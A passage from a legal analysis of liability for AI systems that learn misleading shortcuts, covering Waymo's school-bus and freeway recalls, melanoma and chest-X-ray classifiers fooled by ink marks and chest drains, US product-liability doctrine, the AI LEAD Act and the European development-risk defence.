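The claimant may also have to propose a better predictor. One option would be to build vehicle physics into the network. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) does this, but it models ordinary two-axle vehicles, and the pickup did not move like one. It notes that other vehicle types need different equations, so someone would have had to anticipate badly towed pickups. A simpler proposal would be to make the car slow down for anything already in its lane, regardless of the object's predicted motion.

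### Judging the car as a careful driver

A court could instead ask whether a careful human driver would have made the same mistake, and hold the company liable if not. Almost any competent driver would have slowed down for a pickup sticking out into the lane. The claimant would not need to examine the network's weights or propose an alternative design, and it would hardly matter whether the software had learned a shortcut.

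Traffic law would help too. In many states, a driver who breaks a safety law is negligent for that reason alone, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A rule against passing a stopped school bus is a clear example of such a law.

Waymo's overall safety record would be little help under this standard, just as thirty years of safe driving do not excuse a motorist who runs a red light. A standard that excused Waymo because of its record would give people hit by a robotaxi less protection than people hit by an ordinary car, though refusing that excuse may seem harsh if the cars prevent far more injuries than they cause.

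A more serious objection is that the careful-driver standard can be too lenient. A car with lidar may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no human driver could have seen. If the car hits him because of a software fault, a court that compared it only with a human driver would excuse the company. It is therefore best to treat the standard as a minimum and still allow a product or negligence claim when the car fails at something only a machine could have done.

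### The school-bus recall and the incidents that followed

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intended to do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, with the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

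The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, it knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Waymo did not say whether the new method was learned. A claimant might not need to know, because the previous release is an existing alternative design. It had the same feature for avoiding buses but, according to Waymo, did not behave this way. Waymo could answer that the new method drove better in other situations, but it would need evidence.

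Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents known to NHTSA came after the fix was complete, and that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

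At least one of the later incidents happened differently. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

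Passing the bus was an offence even though five other vehicles also did it. If a child had been hurt and Waymo employed the assistant, Waymo would have been liable for the assistant's carelessness, as Uber would have been for its safety operator's. If the assistant worked for a contractor, the claimant could still argue that letting one mistaken answer send the car past flashing red lights was bad design.

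### What a company owes after release

Section 10 of the current Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. The duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk and can identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it and could act on a warning. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. Not every state accepts this duty.

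The rule suits the delivery van that brakes only when its dashboard light is on. A maker that discovered the shortcut after selling the vans could write to the buyers, who could park them. But Waymo has no buyers to warn, and telling pedestrians that a passing taxi may misjudge towed vehicles would do little to protect them. Ordinary negligence law fits Waymo better, because a company that knows its own cars are unsafe has to take reasonable steps to fix them or keep them off the road.

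American tort law is more reluctant to require makers to fix products they have already sold. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product with reasonable care only if the government ordered the recall or the seller began one voluntarily. Safety regulation fills much of this gap for cars by requiring carmakers to fix safety defects free of charge. The Restatement's rule made sense when a fix meant finding thousands of products and replacing a part. It makes less sense for a maker that can update every van overnight, though a duty to install every improvement would penalise makers for continuing to improve their software. The EU's 2024 Directive explicitly covers updates.

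How quickly a company must act depends on the danger. Cruise updated its cars two days after the bus collision. Waymo began its update nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished on 12 January, while its taxis kept running. That was probably reasonable, because tow trucks rarely pull vehicles in this way and the impacts were minor.

The school-bus problem called for more caution. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and thought there had likely been earlier incidents. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and told Reuters that the company had refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo could point out that its cars still detected and avoided pedestrians while passing a bus. But the pause would have interrupted service for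 only a few hours on school days, and Waymo did restrict where its cars could drive in 2026 while it worked on a fix for flooded roads, according to NHTSA.

### A second failure after notice

A company that knows about a danger can no longer call the next accident unforeseeable. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 because the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Rivers reports that the cars entered closed freeway lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, although no software fix for the closed lanes was available yet.

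If one of those cars had hit a road worker in November, Waymo would have had to explain why it was driving on freeways at all. The worker would also have had a plausible case for punitive damages, as the claimants did in *Benavides*, where Tesla had received official warnings. But a repeated failure does not prove that the first fix was careless, because the second failure may have a different cause. In the January school bus incident, for example, the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer.

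### Recalls and fixes as evidence

A federal rule bars using a later fix to prove a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. It covers only measures that a company takes after the injury in the case. A child hit beside a school bus in October 2025 could not have used Waymo's November update to prove a defect in federal court. The rule would not have stopped a child hit the following January from using the update to show what Waymo already knew.

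California allows such evidence in strict liability claims but not to prove negligence, so a claimant there who argues only that the car drove carelessly would give up useful evidence.

Courts disagree about whether the same rule covers recall notices. Even if a judge admits the notice, the claimant must show that the car in the crash had the defect and that the defect caused the injury. Waymo estimated in its filings that 100 percent of the units had the defect, which settles the first point for any car running the recalled software, but the claimant must still prove causation.

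A Texas rule lets a claimant prove a defect with the maker's written notice to a purchaser. Waymo sends no such notices because it owns the cars, so the rule may not help someone injured in Austin.

Cruise predicted that constant software improvements would make voluntary recalls common. If juries treated each one as an admission of fault, a developer that promptly reported its mistakes could look worse in court than one that kept quiet about them.

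### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers companies that deploy a learned controller as well as those that make it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. It cited an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

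The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. A defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that another person or entity was at fault. The claimant must still prove every part of the claim.

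If the Phoenix collisions had injured someone in California in 2026, Waymo could have blamed the tow truck's driver, argued that nobody could have expected such an odd towing arrangement, or disputed that the impact caused the injury, but it could not have asked the jury to blame the software instead of the company.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." When a network has learned a shortcut, it will be hard to tell which testimony the prohibition covers. An engineer who testifies that the network learned the shortcut by itself, and that nobody at the company chose it, comes close to the forbidden defence. But the engineer's further testimony that no available test would have revealed the shortcut is evidence about foreseeability, which the law allows. A judge would probably admit both statements and tell the jury that the company is not excused merely because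 the network learned the shortcut on its own.

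## Skin-cancer software misled by ink marks: warnings, doctors and standalone software

A robotaxi acts on its own predictions, but most medical software gives its answer to a doctor, who decides what to do. The doctor is therefore a possible defendant alongside the maker and the hospital, and is also the person the maker has to warn. Much of this software is not built into a machine, so a court may not treat it as a product.

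### The same moles with and without ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink misleads software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The neural network they tested was already approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths.

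The researchers photographed 130 moles (23 melanomas and 107 harmless) with and without violet ink marks. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. The mole counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Melanomas flagged (sensitivity) | Harmless moles flagged | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
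| Ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 (100%) | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The moles were the same each time, so the 41 extra false alarms are strong evidence that the network reacted to the ink. The ink raised the scores of harmless moles as well as melanomas, and the lower AUC means that the network became worse at telling them apart. A maker might point out that the network also caught one more melanoma, and that missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole, but a maker that wanted more caution could have lowered the alarm threshold.

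Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training, which is plausible, but they did not establish it. The cropped pictures produced only 3 false alarms, against 17 for moles without ink, so the closer view or something else near the edge of the picture probably mattered as well as the ink.

### The chest drain and the untreated patient

Ink marks made the skin network raise more false alarms, whereas a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, can make a network miss the patients who most need help. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a large public set of chest X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without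 a drain.

About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The network's overall AUC of 0.87 looked respectable, but it was 0.94 for the cases with a drain and only 0.77 for the rest. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually much less dangerous once treated, so the network did worst on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

Both cues result from something a doctor has already done, but they lead to different lawsuits. If ink marks mislead the software, the patient has needless surgery and a scar, and may struggle to find a lawyer for such a small claim. Causation is also hard to prove, because a doctor who had marked a mole for removal would probably have removed it whatever the software reported. The claim is stronger if a nurse had marked several moles only to number them.

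The chest-drain shortcut can cause a death if a hospital uses the software to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. A patient with an untreated collapsed lung could go to the bottom of the list and deteriorate while waiting. A doctor can look again at a mole the software has flagged, but has no reason to hurry to a scan it has ranked as routine.

### Evidence from newer medical models

The 2026 research on models suggests that reliance on shortcuts remains easy to miss, but it does not establish that any device now in clinical use relies on one. The MedCLIP study found signs of the same reliance on chest drains in a newer kind of model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text can fail on particular diagnoses despite good average scores.

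Developers often look for such failures by comparing results across recorded categories, such as the patient's sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method misses failures caused by image features that clinical records leave out. Software that looks for unusual images can also miss them if the hospital took the image in a subtly different way.

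An audit can also reveal a real gap but lead the maker to the wrong remedy. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a network's performance on collapsed lungs differed between men and women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the number of chest drains. A maker that saw only the gap might have collected more images of the group with worse results and left the network relying on the drains.

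### Warnings that go to the doctor

In most American states, the learned intermediary rule requires the maker of a prescription drug or medical device to warn the doctor, not the patient. The rule assumes that the doctor will weigh the risk and tell the patient what matters. The current Restatement makes an exception when the maker knows that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk. A phone app that people point at their own moles has no doctor in between, so its maker would have to warn users directly.

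A patient who sues over a missing warning usually has to show that an adequate one would have changed what the doctor did. The claim can go ahead if the dermatologist testifies that she would have wiped off the ink and taken another picture, but it will normally fail if she says she would have removed the mole anyway. Some states presume, unless the maker proves otherwise, that the doctor would have followed an adequate warning.

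In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, California's highest court held that a patient does not have to prove that the doctor would have stopped recommending the treatment. The patient can instead prove that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused. That could help the mole patient, since someone who hears that the alarm may be due to ink will probably ask for a second photograph before agreeing to surgery. It would hardly help the patient at the bottom of the radiologist's list, because nobody asked that patient about the software.

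### Is "do not photograph marked lesions" enough?

Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of pictures meant for a network. This is a good warning because the doctor can see the ink and act on the warning when taking the picture. Tesla's warnings in *Benavides*, by contrast, relied on drivers staying alert for a whole journey.

Whether a warning about ink marks is enough depends partly on which Restatement a court follows. Under the 1965 version, a seller that gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it. Under the stricter current version, if a warning would leave a significant risk, the maker should design the danger out where it reasonably can. Busy clinics will sometimes photograph marked moles by mistake, so a warning would not remove the risk entirely.

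The maker also had fairly simple alternatives. The software could detect violet ink and prompt the user for another picture before giving a score, which would not require retraining the network. The maker could also add marked pictures of harmless moles to the training data. Cropping worked best in the study, but the researchers did it by hand, and ink touching the mole is hard to crop out without losing part of the mole.

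In response, the maker could rely on the current Restatement's separate design test for prescription drugs and devices. A design fails that test only if the risks are so great that well-informed doctors would not use the product for any class of patients. Doctors could sensibly use this software on unmarked moles, so it would pass despite the ink problem. Few courts have adopted the test, however, and it seems a poor fit for software because a programmer may well be able to add a check for ink, while a chemist cannot easily remove a drug's side effect and keep its benefit.

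A warning cannot fix the chest-drain system in the same way. The maker could truthfully warn that the software may miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, but finding those patients is the main reason to buy it. A hospital that followed the warning would still have to read every scan promptly. The maker would have to remove the shortcut or sell the software only for monitoring patients who already have drains.

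### What a published study does to a claim of ignorance

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court judged which risks a maker should have warned about by what an expert in its field would know, and it expected makers to keep up with published research. Healio reported the ink findings to dermatologists on 16 August 2019. A company that has sold melanoma software in the United States since then can hardly argue that the risk from ink was unknown.

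A competitor could reply that Winkler and colleagues tested someone else's network. This is a fair argument that its own product may not have the defect, but a weak excuse for not checking, since the company could test for it by photographing some moles with and without pen marks. For copies sold before the study, the patient may have to rely on a duty to warn after the sale, in states that recognize one. A software company usually knows who its customers are, so it could easily warn them.

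The publicity can also help the maker. If the dermatologist had read about the ink problem, she would have learned nothing new from a further warning, and the patient may have a stronger claim against her than against the maker.

A maker that knows about ink does not necessarily know about every misleading cue. After reading the ink study, it could reasonably have thought that scale bars might also mislead its software, but other cues are harder to guess. Researchers later tested a marketed network by superimposing scale bars from several manufacturers on pictures of the same 130 moles.

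But some tests do not require anyone to guess the cue in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a simple algorithm sort the collapsed-lung cases into groups, using the network's internal data, and then compared the error rates. Only 17 percent of cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error group. A doctor comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method was much less useful on a set of bone and joint X-rays, so failing to find a spurious cue this way would not prove carelessness.

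### The doctor's share and the hospital's

The law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. Removing a harmless mole is not usually negligent, because dermatologists expect to remove several for each melanoma they find. But a doctor should give less weight to an alarm if the mole is marked with ink. In a hypothetical clinic where 20 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, the rates in the ink study imply that about 11 percent of alarms on unmarked moles would be correct, but only about 4 percent of alarms on marked ones. A dermatologist who knew this and operated solely because of the software's alarm would be hard to defend.

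A radiologist who reads a scan and misses an obvious collapsed lung may be negligent whatever the software reported, but it is much harder to blame one who had not yet reached the scan because the hospital's software had put it last in the queue.

The claim against the hospital would then be about how it chose, tested and supervised the software. It could have run the software on its own old scans and compared patients with and without drains. A hospital might not think of that comparison, which is a reason to put more of the fault on the maker, but the chest-drain problem has been in print since 2019. The hospital is also vicariously liable for doctors it employs. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a court may still hold the hospital liable for them if it presented them to patients as its own staff. The hospital is less likely to be held strictly liable, because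 courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service, not selling the devices they use.

The jury's division of fault can change the total the patient receives, because many states limit damages for pain and suffering in claims against doctors and hospitals. Suppose a missed collapsed lung causes $1 million in financial losses and $3 million in pain and disability. The jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the maker and 40 percent on the hospital, each pays only its share, and the state caps the hospital's payment for pain and disability at $500,000. The maker owes $2.4 million. The hospital's share would be $1.6 million, but the cap reduces it to $900,000. If federal law blocks the claim against the maker but the jury can still assign the maker 60 percent of the fault, the patient receives only the hospital's $900,000.

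### When federal approval blocks a claim

Since 1976, a federal statute has barred states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The US Supreme Court treats most duties under tort law as state requirements, so the statute can block, or "pre-empt", an injured patient's claim. Whether it does depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

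In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker component. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The Supreme Court let the claims proceed because that kind of review assesses equivalence, not safety. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which involves examining whether the device itself is safe and effective, and the Court held that the federal statute blocked the design and warning claims. The Court noted that the FDA spends about 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval and about 20 on a clearance.

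The great majority of AI devices on the American market have gone through clearance, so patients can usually sue the makers. One exception in skin cancer is MelaFind, an optical scanner for suspicious moles. The FDA gave it premarket approval in 2011, so the reasoning in *Riegel* would protect its maker. DermaSensor, a newer skin-cancer device, reached the market in 2024 by a third route, for new kinds of device with moderate risk. The Supreme Court has not decided how pre-emption applies to devices that take that route. European approval, which the network in the ink study had, does not block claims under American state law.

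Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether patients can sue over a maker's failure to report malfunctions to the FDA. Where courts allow such claims, a company that received complaints about ink marks and failed to make a required report could be liable.

The rule in *Riegel* seems hard to justify when the defect is a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a system on its overall results and never learn how badly it performs on untreated patients. The approval would still block an injured patient's claim, even though the FDA had never weighed the risk that led to the injury.

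### Is standalone software a product?

Software inside a car is part of a product, but a skin classifier may be only a program that a clinic runs over the internet. That program can count as a medical device under federal law, but this does not settle whether it is a product under a state's tort law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

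The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a chatbot case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's app, took his own life. Judge Anne Conway, who had to assume at that stage of the case that the allegations were true, held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She cited a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver who hit the plaintiff.

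This distinction fits the skin software fairly well, because the patient is complaining about how the network computes a score, not about an idea it expresses. But a score is also information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered an algorithm that scored criminal defendants for judges deciding whether to release them before trial, and refused to treat it as a product. A maker would compare that score with the one its software gives doctors. The patient could answer that nobody distributed the court algorithm commercially, while the maker sells its software to clinics.

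The patient can find a better analogy in an older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Software that measures a mole and returns a probability is much more like the compass than the book.

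No appeals court reviewed *Garcia*. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to a case citation in the National Law Review. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in January after the parties agreed to settle. An article for AI companies on Mondaq describes the product question as unresolved. That understates what Conway wrote, though no trial tested her ruling.

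The dispute has since moved to ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated a group of suits against its developer, OpenAI, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in Florida in October, in suits over a mass shooting.

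If product liability did not apply, the mole patient might still have a negligence claim. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had not extended product liability to them. The patient could likewise argue that a careful developer would have tested for ink. In states that use the risk-utility test, negligence and product-liability claims would rest on much the same evidence. Losing the product-liability claim would hurt the patient more in a state that uses the consumer-expectations test, or in a case that depends on inferring a defect from the malfunction.

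### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would define AI systems as products across the United States, as the EU's 2024 Directive does for software. It would also let injured people sue in federal court.

The bill would also treat a learned shortcut as part of the design. Its definition of design covers the choice of training data, the training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result from the usual development process. A maker could not avoid a design claim by saying that no engineer had chosen to rely on ink.

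Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. A claimant alleging careless design would generally have to propose a reasonable alternative, unless the original design was manifestly unreasonable. A claimant alleging inadequate warnings would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, so the ink study would still be important evidence.

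Under the bill, deployers such as hospitals would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A clinic that photographed a marked mole by oversight, despite clear instructions, would probably not have misused the software intentionally. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case on request. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinic might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with hospitals to limit their liability unreasonably.

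A malpractice suit under state law would probably survive, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill might also help patients whose claims *Riegel* now blocks, because the medical device statute bars requirements imposed by states, not claims created by Congress. A maker would no doubt argue that Congress had left the safety of approved devices to the FDA, and the bill does not address that argument.

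The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it there. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

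## The German airbag case and the English blood case: what a maker could have discovered

A published study of ink marks can undermine an American maker's claim that it could not have known about the problem. In Europe, a maker relying on the development-risk defence would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The defence dates from the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which will still cover products sold before the 2024 Directive applies. A German judgment about airbags and an English one about infected blood are the best guides to how the defence would apply to a learned shortcut.

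### Airbags that fired without a crash

On 24 April 2003, both side airbags next to the driver of a BMW 330d went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and led to a stroke. He sued the carmaker and lost in two courts. The case then went to Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which gave judgment on 16 June 2009 (*Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags*, VI ZR 107/08).

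The appeal court had accepted expert evidence that hard knocks to the underside of the car caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The airbag system fired as designed, in effect using vibration as a proxy for a collision. The judgment mentions sensors and control software but no trained component, and engineers almost certainly wrote the firing rule. A learned trigger could also mistake a knock for a crash if its training data included few potholes.

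### How the German court judges a design

The appeal court had found no design defect, reasoning that the state of the art offered no way to prevent the misfire and that possible improvements did not matter because they were elaborate and expensive. The Bundesgerichtshof called this contradictory, because a technically possible measure cannot lie beyond the state of science and technology. It suspected that the lower court had confused what was possible with what carmakers usually did.

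Under the German test, a court first asks which safer designs the newest science and technology allowed when the maker put the product on the market. The court does not limit itself to industry practice, because a whole industry can lag behind what is possible. But a maker only has to adopt a safer design that was ready for series production, not one that existed only on paper or was still in trials. In the airbag case, an expert had suggested ultrasonic sensors around the car, which would confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The appeal court had not properly established whether such a system was ready by early 2000.

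Once a measure is shown to be feasible, the maker must adopt it if that is reasonable, considering the size of the danger, production costs, the effect on sales, consumers' habits and the balance of costs and benefits. Courts expect more when lives are at risk than when only property is. The judges compared this step with the American risk-utility test.

If no reasonable design removes the danger, the court has to decide whether the maker should have sold the product at all, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the product's benefits. Even if selling it was acceptable, the maker must warn users of dangers they do not generally know about, so that they can decide whether to accept the risk and try to protect themselves. When health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning. German courts may presume that the user would have heeded a clear warning,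 unless the facts suggest otherwise.

Under this test, a paper showing that driving networks rely on the brake light can count against a van maker as evidence that the danger was discoverable. But the paper's remedy may not count as an available design if researchers have tried it only in video games. The maker could then have a good defence to a design claim but still have a duty to warn of the danger.

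### Why a failed repair did not excuse the carmaker

The carmaker's best argument was about the warning. The appeal court found that the company first learned that this model's side airbags could misfire when it received a report on 3 August 2000, months after the car's first registration. The report, by Germany's federal road research institute, covered 692 accidents with suspected airbag malfunctions. The carmaker already knew of misfires in the previous version. It had recalled those cars in 1999, after incidents in Mexico and the United States, and changed their software. The claimant's car had a newer airbag system with software that the company had changed again, so the appeal court thought the company could reasonably believe it had solved the problem.

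The Bundesgerichtshof held that the lower court should have asked what knowledge was objectively available, not when the company received a report. It also held that the lower court had defined the danger too narrowly. The defence requires that the general risk of malfunction in the chosen design was undiscoverable, not just the specific fault in the claimant's car. The company knew that its electronically triggered side airbags could misfire, so the danger was known even though the company mistakenly believed it had fixed them.

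The judges sent the case back without ruling that the car was defective, because the lower court had not made the necessary findings on feasible designs, their cost and the need for a warning. They added that a maker has a duty to respond to dangers discovered after the sale, even if no one could have discovered them earlier.

A maker of learned controllers could easily repeat the carmaker's mistake. Suppose it discovers that its van brakes only when the dashboard light is on, so it masks the dashboard and retrains the network. If the retrained network relies on the van's recent speed instead and the van hits someone, the maker will have known of the general risk and wrongly believed that it had removed it.

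### The most advanced accessible knowledge

The defence was controversial from the start. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces it to thalidomide, a drug that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In 1976, the European Commission proposed that makers should pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Opponents replied that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and discourage innovation. The 1985 Directive included the defence but let each country remove it, as Finland and Luxembourg did.

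The British version of the defence seemed more generous to makers. It applied unless a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect." The Commission sued, arguing that this replaced strict liability with negligence. It lost in the European Court of Justice, in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because it could not point to any British ruling that had applied the statute in that way. But the judges also explained that a maker must prove the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge accessible when it put the product on the market. What the maker itself knew and what was usual in its industry are irrelevant.

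The European Court of Justice also refused to limit that knowledge to the maker's own industry. A carmaker therefore cannot dismiss the 2018 study of pneumonia detectors just because it appeared in a medical journal. If the study revealed a danger that also affects driving networks, a court can presume that the carmaker knew of it.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, thought that a single isolated opinion could make a risk foreseeable. He made an exception for research that had little chance of reaching a European maker, such as a study published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. Machine translation has made that exception much narrower because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, it is now harder to plead ignorance. Unpublished company research is a more relevant example today. A rival AI developer's private finding about shortcuts would probably not count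 against a carmaker that had no access to it.

### A known infection in an unknown bag

The High Court's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood or blood products in England and Wales since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but did not volunteer this to patients, who rarely asked. The judge, Mr Justice Burton, used a figure of about one infected bag in a hundred. For part of the period, nobody could tell which bags were infected, because scientists had not yet discovered the virus or had no test for it. Routine screening began in September 1991.

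The blood authorities argued that the defence should apply if no accessible knowledge could have revealed the infection in the particular bag. The claimants argued that it applied only if nobody could have known that blood carried such infections at all. The Directive refers to discovering "the existence of the defect," which supports either reading. A neighbouring defence favours the authorities' reading, since it uses "defect" to mean one in the individual product. Burton nevertheless agreed with the claimants. He reasoned that the Directive was meant to protect makers from unknown risks, so a maker that keeps supplying a product with a known risk remains liable.

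Burton relied partly on Tesauro's view that makers can protect themselves against foreseeable risks by doing more research or by buying insurance, which does not require anyone to identify the infected bag. The authorities had no real choice about supplying blood, but Burton thought they could still have accepted responsibility for the injuries.

Courts elsewhere had disagreed about known risks that nobody could detect in the individual item. Burton discussed these three cases:

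| Case | Known risk | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| German mineral-water bottle (1995) | Reusable bottles of fizzy water can explode | No |
| Dutch blood transfusion (1999) | Blood from a recently infected donor can carry HIV | Yes |
| Australian oysters (2000) | Oysters can carry hepatitis A | Yes |

The last two cases support makers less than they appear to, because Burton doubted that anyone had argued the point properly in either case, and the Australian statute refers to "that defect," which suggests it means the defect in the item sold.

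Burton also decided when the infection had become discoverable in individual donations, in case he was wrong about the defence. The summary in the High Court law report, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), gives the date as 1 March 1990. On the authorities' reading, they would therefore have had a defence for blood supplied in the two years before that date.

The screening test behind that date detected about 90 percent of donations infected with one strain of the virus but only about 30 percent of those infected with the others. This suggests that a maker cannot call a shortcut undiscoverable merely because the available tests miss many shortcuts.

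### How specific must the knowledge be?

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to fire airbags, using recordings of crash tests and ordinary driving. In each crash test, a cable pulls the car towards a barrier and releases it just before impact. The release causes a small jolt, so the network learns to treat a shock as a crash only after a jolt. It does well on crash tests left out of its training because they contain the same jolt. In a collision on the road, no cable release causes that jolt, so the airbag fires too late to save the driver.

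The carmaker could have known about this problem at three levels of detail:

- Trained networks sometimes rely on coincidences in their data.
- Networks trained on recordings from one kind of site sometimes rely on features of that site.
- This network waits for the jolt from the cable.

The carmaker would say that only the last of these counts. An engineer who knows only that networks learn shortcuts does not know which shortcut to look for, just as one who knows only that metal can break does not know which bolt will fail. The blood authorities knew the disease, how it spread and roughly how often. Even in the airbag case, the known danger, that side airbags of this type could misfire, was fairly specific. If the most general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no maker of a trained system could ever use it, yet European lawmakers kept it in the 2024 Directive.

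Izquierdo Grau accepts something close to that result. He argues that unpredictability is an inherent risk of any product that uses AI, so a maker cannot call it unknown. He was writing about the 2022 proposal for the Directive and wanted the defence removed for such products or interpreted very narrowly. His argument has some force as a reason to change the law, but it goes too far as an interpretation of a defence that lawmakers decided to keep.

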